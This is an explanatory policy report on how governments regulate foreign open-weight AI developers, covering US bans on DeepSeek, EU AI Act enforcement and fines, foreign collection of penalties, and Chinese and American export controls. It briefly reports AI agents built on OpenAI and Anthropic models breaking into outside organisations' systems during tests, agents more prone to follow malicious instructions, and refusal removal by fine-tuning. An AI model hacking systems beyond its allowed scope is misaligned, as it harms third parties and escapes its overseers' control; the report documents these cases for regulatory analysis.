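The Entity List, another Commerce Department instrument, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending American goods, software or technology to a listed company. It doesn't forbid Americans to download what the company publishes. Commerce listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, but people in the United States could still use the GLM-5.2 model that the company, now also called Z.ai, released under the MIT licence in June 2026. According to National Law Review, evaluators at the US government's standards institute called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Sending Zhipu unpublished technical information might still need a licence.

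The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H list, includes Tencent. In December 2025, nine lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, according to Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge Pentagon To Add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to List* (2025). The list serves as a warning to government suppliers rather than a formal sanction, and a company on it falls within the wider class in section 1532. In June 2026, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) relayed a claim by unnamed sources that Washington had postponed action to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

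Other measures are known only from press reports. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, describes discussions about sanctions on Chinese laboratories, official security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. The Commerce Department reportedly drafted supply-chain rules for Chinese open models in summer 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and staff changes at the White House later strengthened supporters of restrictions. The newest rule in this area, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, not Americans' use of Chinese models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final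 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The reported order on hosts could discourage use without banning it. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that regulators would create enough legal risk to make banks and other regulated companies avoid the models. He warned against frightening the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to less reliable hosts. OpenAI competes with the Chinese laboratories and would probably gain from such a policy, but his warning about start-ups is still plausible. The order would need authority from a statute, since a president can't create new liability just by announcing it.

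### Data exposure, hidden faults and cost

Supporters' best argument is that a government shouldn't send its data to servers under another government's authority. The Homeland Security order warns that prompts typed by officials or contractors could reach the Chinese state and reveal information about American citizens or programmes. This is a good reason to ban the chatbot and the API, but a weak one to ban running the weights on an agency's own server. The order's complaint about collecting account data covers only "DeepSeek-hosted instances", as quoted in Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who criticised the order, accepted that there are good grounds for keeping DeepSeek's app and servers away from government systems, according to CNews.

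The order also claims that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order cites research on DeepSeek's iPhone app to support this, but faults in an app are very weak evidence about the model's weights.

GovCon Exec's *NIST Review* describes a government comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones that found the DeepSeek models weaker in both security and performance. In one set of tests, software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws more often when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The rate rose from 19 per cent to about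 27 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this.

Weaknesses like these remain when an agency runs the model itself, so they justify some caution about local copies, but not obviously a permanent ban on one developer, because both studies tested models from 2025 and an agency could test a newer one before using it. An agency that removes DeepSeek may also replace it with Qwen or Kimi. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that these models also worry national security officials, but the order names only DeepSeek.

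Critics also object to the cost. Chinese open models are popular with American companies because they are cheap and can run on existing hardware without a licence fee, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. The Decoder adds that restrictions would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, and that cyber defenders also use open models. These objections matter much more for a nationwide ban than for the existing orders, because small companies may be unable to afford the American substitutes that agencies usually can.

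### Why a ban produces no safety documents

The bans give DeepSeek little reason to document its models. Under the 2018 Act, a supplier has 30 days to answer the council's recommendation and, once notified of an order, 60 days to appeal it to a federal court in Washington. DeepSeek could describe its safety work at either stage, and Homeland Security must review the order every year. But much of the order concerns Chinese law and the location of DeepSeek's servers, which a safety report cannot change. A developer that only gives away weights also loses no sales when an agency stops using them.

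A developer can also avoid these bans without documenting anything. If the Toronto company published a dangerous model with no safety testing, neither the defence act nor the DeepSeek order would apply, because the company is Canadian and neither measure names it. The government would have to make a separate order against it.

A government that wants documents can instead make them a condition of purchase. The General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, already has contract terms on protecting government data, according to ExecutiveGov. It could use similar terms to ask for safety tests and training records. If a product uses a free foreign model, though, the condition would fall on the American firm selling the product. Like the Boston firm under the EU rules, that firm would lack the developer's records.

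## Investigating and fining a developer that has no local presence

A government can stop buying a model without the developer's help, but most of the EU's powers over model providers depend on the provider responding. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or a withdrawal, and fine a provider that refuses. It used its power to demand information in August 2026. If a developer has no staff or assets in the EU, the Commission could follow every step correctly and still be unable to collect the fine.

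Suppose the Toronto company publishes a successor model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the upload counts as placing it on the EU market. The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the company has the full set of duties. It has not appointed a representative or published a training summary, and it ignores letters from EU regulators.

### Requesting information

The case might begin with a complaint. According to Mondaq, a company that builds a model into its own system can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider is breaking the Act. The firm in Lyon would have good reason to complain, because it needs the Toronto company's documentation.

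According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. A dialogue cannot continue if the Toronto company never replies.

The next step is a formal request for the provider's documentation or any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The provider or its representative must answer. This provider has no representative, so the Commission sends the request to the provider in Toronto.

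If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can fine it for that alone, without showing that the model is dangerous. But the Commission must still show that the company is a provider, by proving that the upload placed the model on the EU market. A developer that disputes this may prefer not to answer, because its answers could include evidence against it, such as the number of European downloads or a plan to advertise in Germany. The companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot did answer in Italy, and their denial that European law applied led to an order against them the same day.

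Article 36 of China's Data Security Law may give a Chinese laboratory a further reason not to answer. It forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether the AI Office is such a body, but a cautious laboratory might ask for permission first or cite the law to justify refusing.

### Evaluating the model

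The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board that represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. One is to assess compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, as is easily the case when a developer doesn't answer a request. The other is to investigate EU-wide risks from a systemic-risk model, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

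The Commission may request access through an API or by other technical means. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It may appoint outside experts, but must first consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, or have had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months.

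Refusing access is another ground for a fine. The Toronto company's weights are public, so evaluators can download and test the model even if the company refuses. If the model were closed, they could test only what an ordinary customer could. They still can't see the company's training records, internal test results or unreleased versions, so they could learn a lot about what the model can do but much less about whether the company met its duties.

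### Ordering a change, a withdrawal or a recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and appointing a representative; reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"; or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These requests are in effect orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

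In an emergency, the Commission may be able to act before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, because the July 2026 rules allow interim measures. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show urgency, a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement. A developer could challenge this power, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Act requires the Commission to set only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. If the developer ignores an interim measure, the Commission is in the same position as before it imposed the measure.

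Article 93 doesn't define "withdraw" or "recall", but the Act defines both elsewhere for AI systems. Withdrawal is a measure aiming to prevent a system's further supply, and recall is a measure aiming to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same meanings apply to models, the Toronto company could comply with a recall by making a serious effort, even if thousands of people had already copied the weights and most copies remained in use.

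| Possible instruction | Can the Toronto company carry it out? | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the original page | Yes | None |
| Block visitors from the EU | Yes, if the host offers this or the company moves the file | None |
| Ask hosts to remove re-uploaded copies | It can ask | Removes some public copies, but not private ones |
| Warn everyone who downloaded the model | Only if it collected contact details | Some users may stop |
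| Publish a safer version | Yes, with more training | Helps only users who switch |
| Revoke the licence | Doubtful under MIT, and Apache 2.0 is expressly irrevocable | Little, especially among users who ignore licences |

Withdrawal has a fairly clear meaning for open weights, since the company can stop supplying the file. Recall would mostly mean telling people about a problem, which could be worth doing because cautious organisations may well act on an official warning. But a fine for failing to retrieve every copy would be hard to justify, because Article 101 requires the provider to have acted intentionally or negligently, and even a careful provider could not retrieve them all.

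### The size of the fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. If the Toronto company earns €70 million a year, 3 per cent is only €2.1 million, but it could be fined up to €15 million, more than a fifth of its revenue. Alibaba's limit would be about $4.1 billion, based on the group revenue it reported for the year to March 2025. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so a small developer would not automatically face the maximum.

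Some published accounts give different maximum fines. Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, mentions 7 per cent, but that is the Act's limit for prohibited uses of AI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for such refusals, so a provider can be fined as much for them as for breaching one of its main duties.

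Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply in an official EU language. The Commission doesn't have to consider a late reply, and it can make a decision if the company doesn't reply. The company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the Court may also increase it.

Article 101 seems to give the Commission no way to increase a penalty the longer a company fails to respond. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment", such as a sum for each day of delay, in its rules for setting the amount, but grants no power to impose one. The July 2026 rules also introduce limitation periods for imposing and enforcing fines, so an uncollected fine eventually expires.

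### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, but Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, but it did not name them or their countries.

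Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, as quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures are more reliable because her own institution sent the requests and because they roughly match the announced total.

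She also confirmed to the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not name (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). Article 91 applies only to providers, so the Commission evidently believes that each recipient has placed a model on the EU market. It is unclear whether the Commission considers uploading a model enough by itself, because some recipients may also sell API access or offer a chatbot in Europe.

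Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the letters "simple requests for information", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, and Mondaq describes a similar rule for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91 gives model providers no such option, and dpa reports that the requests to Chinese companies were binding. Regnier probably meant only that the Commission was not yet accusing anyone.

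The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have gone furthest. During tests, agents built on the two companies' models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relays a report that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office sent its requests after finding these insufficient. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Even so, both companies have European customers and signed the code of practice, so they have much more reason to cooperate than a developer that only releases weights.

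On 9 October, Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses. By December, the Commission had apparently not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any model provider, or disclosed who had failed to reply. This is weak evidence of reluctance, since, as Christoph points out, the Commission's first proceedings under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines within a year.

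The AI Office also has to choose its cases. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, argued that such a small team should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If the Office follows that advice, it will focus on foreign open-weight developers that publish one of the strongest models rather than those that only fail to provide a training summary.

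### Why foreign courts will not collect the fine

Within the EU, the Commission can collect a fine without a new trial. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national authorities enforce its decisions through their ordinary procedures for collecting debts. If the Toronto company had a bank account in Frankfurt or a customer in Madrid who owed it money, those would be the obvious assets to seize. A creditor can also seize an EU trade mark, so a developer that registers its model's name as one has an asset that can be used to collect the fine.

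Large foreign companies usually have business in Europe that they would put at risk by refusing to pay a fine. For example, the Commission has fined two Chinese shopping sites that sell to Europeans every day, AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), under the Digital Services Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

The Commission would need a Canadian court to collect a fine in Canada, and the court would almost certainly refuse. Courts in common-law countries do not enforce another state's penal or tax laws, and many also refuse to enforce other claims by which a foreign state exercises its public powers. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in *The Antelope* (1825), "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The rule parallels the second half of *Lotus*, because an Ontario judge who ordered a company to pay a Brussels fine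 would be letting the EU exercise its power in Canada.

Whether a payment is a penalty depends on the purpose of the law behind it, not on what the payment is called. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether the law punishes an offence against the public or gives a private remedy to an injured person. A fine under Article 101 punishes and deters without compensating anyone. Many US states also exclude fines and penalties from their statutes on recognising foreign money judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which the EU has joined, doesn't help the Commission because it covers civil and commercial matters, not administrative ones.

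The rule leaves some room for claims for compensation. In *United States v. Ivey* (1996), the Ontario Court of Appeal allowed the US government to recover the cost of cleaning up a Michigan waste site from defendants in Ontario. The US government relied on a public environmental statute, but it was seeking the return of money it had spent. By the same logic, the homeowner whose heating app caused a fire could have more success in Ontario than the Commission. If she won damages from the Toronto company in a French court with a proper connection to the case, her judgment would be an ordinary civil debt.

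States can make exceptions by treaty, and EU members enforce many of one another's fines. A similar agreement with China or the United States on AI fines looks unlikely, because each government would have to help punish its own companies for breaking foreign rules.

An uncollected fine can still have some effect. It could be collected if the Toronto company opened an office in Paris before the limitation period ended, and a European buyer would find the debt when checking the company's liabilities. The fine therefore makes it more expensive to enter the European market later, though it has the least effect on a developer that never planned to do so.

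### Clearview AI

Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that shows no intention of paying. Clearview collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that identifies people from a picture. It sells this service mainly to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying with the first decision. The Dutch authority announced a fine of €30.5 million in September 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public record of Clearview paying any of it.

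Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by arguing that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that the decision was unenforceable. It may well be right that the decision is unenforceable but wrong that the law did not apply. That law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, even if they sell them nothing.

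The British case also concerned whether the law covered Clearview. The UK's data protection regulator fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022. The First-tier Tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview by then served only foreign law enforcement and national security bodies and their contractors. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that the law can apply to a company that gives its clients the means to monitor people, and that Clearview's automated collection and sorting of images was itself monitoring. It also held that working for foreign governments does not exempt a private company from the law. The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. After three years of litigation, the regulator had established its power to fine Clearview but had not shown that it could collect the money.

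European efforts against Clearview have since shifted from fining the company to pursuing the people who run it. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A criminal case could matter if one of them travelled to Europe, just as it mattered in *Lotus* that the lieutenant came ashore. Article 101 offers no equivalent because it provides for fines on the provider, not its managers.

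Like the Toronto company, Clearview has no obvious assets to seize, but it runs a continuing service, so authorities can act against its local customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. Acting against users works poorly for published weights, because an engineer in Lyon doesn't break the AI Act merely by running a model whose developer failed to document it. A published model also keeps working even if its developer does nothing more, whereas Clearview's database needs new photographs of Europeans to stay useful.

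### 4chan and Ofcom

The dispute between 4chan and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is closer to an unanswered request under Article 91. 4chan is an American message board with no British office. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom asked it for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for information about its worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Press reports from March 2026 describe further fines of £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages. 4chan has refused to pay.

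In August 2025, 4chan and the operator of another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands have no force in the United States and violate the First Amendment. Ofcom has argued that it is immune from the suit as part of a foreign state, so the court could dismiss the case without deciding whether its demands have force there. In practice 4chan doesn't need to win, because Ofcom would still have to ask an American court to enforce the fines, and would face both the rule against enforcing foreign penalties and the free-speech argument.

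An American weights-only developer could copy this strategy, and its free-speech claim would be strongest against an order to withdraw its weights. The Toronto company could not rely on the First Amendment but would not need to, because the rule on penalties already protects it in Canada.

Ofcom can go further and ask a British court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. Blocking 4chan would deprive British users of the whole service unless they used a virtual private network. Blocking the Toronto company's download page would affect only new users, and the company has no advertising or British payments to cut off.

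### Testing public weights without the developer

Publishing weights gives regulators access to the model itself, which the developer of a closed model can withhold. In October 2026, the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house science service) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) were already testing Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua, citing a Politico report.

The Joint Research Centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers to compare their abilities, limits and risks with those of American and European models. A Commission spokesman said the Commission had not negotiated special access or licences with the Chinese developers and did not plan to use the models for its own work. ENISA was testing "several" Chinese models. It also had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but those companies had to grant that access.

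A tester who has the weights can do some things that ordinary API access doesn't allow. The tester can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, then measure how much the model would help someone planning a cyberattack. The tester can also examine the model's internal calculations, and can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same file, whereas a company can change the model behind an API at any time. The developer can't watch the tests, so the Commission doesn't need to order it to turn off its logs.

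These tests are research, not a formal evaluation under Article 92, but they could lead to one. The Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission. If tests showed a model trained with less than 10^25 operations matched the most advanced ones, the results could also support designating it as a systemic-risk model. A published finding could persuade hosts and cautious customers to drop the model even if the developer never answered a letter.

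Testing a model reveals little about whether its provider has met the duties that apply to every provider. A model that reproduces a French novel was probably trained on it, but the output doesn't show where the developer got the text or whether the publisher had reserved its rights. The Commission still needs answers from the companies that received the copyright questions in August.

The other weakness is that the Joint Research Centre can test the Toronto company's model only after the company publishes it, when anyone else can download it too. Giving the AI Office access before release would avoid this problem, but Article 92 can require such access only from developers the Act already covers, and it works only if they comply.

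## Control by the developer's home government and by chip exporters

A developer's own government can demand to see a model before anyone has downloaded it, and can punish a refusal, because the developer's staff, computers and bank accounts are in its territory. A foreign regulator lacks this enforcement power. In October 2026 China proposed using it to put its most capable AI models under export control. The United States has mostly left published weights alone and has instead tried to control the chips that foreign developers train on. Both governments have also protected their companies from foreign regulators.

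### Acting before the upload

Before a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights, an official could order it to delay the release, hand over its test results or train the model further. The order would affect every copy, because all of them would still be on the laboratory's machines. An order issued after publication would affect only the laboratory's own copies and its download page.

Reuters reported in summer 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. Two of Reuters' sources thought any limits might apply only to future models. In a commentary on the report, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster suggests that a company might take down a model's page after release to show formal compliance.

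A home government can also act against a company that tries to leave. Manus, a start-up that built AI agents in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), Chinese authorities prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. The move to Singapore did not prevent the ban, presumably because Manus still had people or interests in China that the authorities could reach.

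### Which models China's draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until 15 November. 新华网, the state news agency's site, reprinted the announcement as *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

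The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its capabilities are at a "global leading level", meaning among the top ten in the world.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training or use. A developer could therefore publish its weights and still need a licence to send its training code to a partner in Singapore.

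Training data is a separate ground for control. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for models trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) seems to combine the tests, so that a model would need a licence only if it was trained on important data and also had either two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's account is more convincing because it works through the draft entry by entry. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also treats the three capability tests as alternatives. If they are right, a two-trillion-parameter model trained only on ordinary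 web pages would need a licence.

The important-data entry has two exclusions. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data used, provided that it didn't materially improve core research capabilities in its field, the developer took security measures and the model does not reproduce the data. If the ministries measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens could include up to 36 billion tokens of important data. The three capability tests still apply to a model that qualifies for either exclusion.

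### What the three tests catch

The parameter test matters most for now. ChinaTalk, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. It found none that had reached an estimated 10^26 operations by 20 October 2026, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25.

The difference comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the six-operations rule gives:

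6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

This estimate is about the same as Epoch AI's for the largest Chinese runs. It is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only a fifth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. Alibaba would need to train this model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. A test based only on compute at that level would therefore miss the model, although it is among the largest anyone has published.

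A developer can easily stay below the parameter threshold. ChinaTalk points out that developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a laboratory could release one with 1.9 trillion. The top-ten test may be meant to catch such models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong counts it among the world's ten best.

That test is vague. The ministries would rely on rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign evaluators and large platforms, but they don't name any. The rankings can concern overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. ChinaTalk thinks a top-ten place on any one measure could be enough, so a developer might need a licence because its model ranked well on safety. Rankings also change within weeks, so a model could become subject to control after the developer signs a contract but before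 it delivers the weights.

### Registration and automatic licences

The licence requirements were only a proposal in October, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. An exporter must register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations that require registration. The duty also covers exports already under way, and exporters must decide for themselves whether it applies to them. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision with a similar interim scheme, and sees the ownership rule as a response to the Manus case.

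Publishing weights seems to fall within the second situation, because an MIT or Apache licence permits use in any country. The form suits such a release badly because it asks for the recipient, destination and expected price. But it also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. A social media account run by Chinese state television reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to the Chinese-language newspaper report *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* (世界新聞網). At least two developers therefore seem to have registered as a step before publication, and the government let them go ahead.

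The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. The exclusion does not cover new releases, because a model is not public until the developer uploads it. The Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes these releases from technology that is already public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that such exports could "proceed upon registration".

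How a covered model is treated therefore depends heavily on how it reaches foreign users. The table is based on the ministry's answers to reporters, which 华尔街见闻 printed in full in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

| Route abroad | Do the weights leave China? | Treatment once the draft is in force |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website run from China | No | Outside the control |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Yes, in reduced form | Outside the control |
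| The developer's own cloud abroad | Yes | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Weights handed to one foreign customer | Yes | Covered, with an ordinary licence |
| New open-source release | Yes, to everyone | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Weights already published | They have already left | Outside the control |

Under these rules, a laboratory that sends its weights to a hospital in Madrid needs an ordinary licence, while one that publishes them worldwide can get an automatic one. This makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse but more as industrial policy, since Chinese laboratories have won foreign users by publishing weights and the ministry says it wants to encourage open source. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a Xinhua report, quotes the ministry giving both safety and openness as reasons.

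An open-source release may still be impossible if the technology falls into a banned category, because automatic licences are only available for restricted exports. One banned category is AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. The drafters probably didn't mean to include general models that can write malware when asked, but that becomes less clear as such models become more capable. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which many good coding models can do to some extent, is restricted rather than banned.

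Automatic licensing places little burden on developers now, but it gives the ministry advance notice of each important release and a procedure it could later make slower or stricter without a new law. These powers probably matter more than any release the draft would stop in 2026. ChinaTalk adds that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the revised catalogue takes effect, because the exclusion would cover models already published by then.

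China's export controls don't require the documents that the EU or California requires. The registration form covers who receives the technology, for what purpose and at what price, and the ministry has not asked for safety tests or a summary of the training data. A developer could therefore export a model with the Chinese state's full approval and still breach the EU's AI Act.

### American controls on model weights

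The United States first tried requiring licences for model weights in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, under control-list entry 4E091. It expressly excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, on the reasoning that a rival could download something better. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before most companies would have had to comply.

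The exclusion for published weights followed a general principle of US export law. Technology or software is "published", and therefore outside most export controls, once anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. The principle protects scientific exchange, and officials gain little from licensing exports of something already available in every country.

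The 2025 rule would have left an awkward gap for foreign regulators. An American company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to a customer in Brazil, but it could have published the same weights for everyone, including that customer, without one. The Chinese draft has almost the same gap, except that the Chinese ministry would be told before the release.

The principle has limits. If a licence forbids users to pass on the weights, or the developer gives them only to approved researchers, the model may not count as published, even if many people have it. The Commerce Department has also made exceptions. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled files that are ready to load into a machine to make the frame or receiver of a gun, even when they are on public websites. It could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models.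 An American developer could then argue, as in *Bernstein*, that the government was restraining its speech, but a laboratory in Hangzhou could not use that argument against its own government.

The Commerce Department can act quickly against a single company. In June 2026 it sent a letter barring foreign parties from using two AI models, and Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban is listed in the 22 June issue of a bulletin by a Shenzhen government trade centre, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The department had revoked the ban by 6 July, according to a later issue of the bulletin. As the bulletin describes it, the ban applied to using the models, so it went further than the 2025 rule, which concerned only moving the weights.

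The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it controls. It would have done little to restrict published weights. Webster notes that the leading American developers don't publish their best models, so nobody has seen whether the US government would stop such a release. He thinks it might, given the controls on Anthropic's models.

### Controlling the chips

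A government can also influence foreign developers by controlling the chips they need. Most advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or manufacturing equipment, so US export law treats many of them as subject to American rules wherever they are, including a chip made in Taiwan and bought by a Malaysian data centre. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese laboratories have been able to rent them in other countries.

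On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports two main changes. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The newspaper reports that the rule took effect at once, but the law firm Morrison Foerster gives the effective date as 19 November, presumably the date of formal publication.

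The rule can affect a developer that has never had an American customer. Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory rents chips from an operator in Malaysia, trains a model there and publishes the weights on ModelScope. Because the laboratory has no office or sales in the United States, a Californian court would struggle to hear a case against it. But the Malaysian operator risks losing its supply of chips if it ignores the rule, so it has a strong reason to ask who its customer is and perhaps to turn the laboratory away.

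Suppliers already face such pressure. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, violated export rules. According to the Commerce and Justice Departments, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked it for records. Singapore and Malaysia have also investigated where the chips went.

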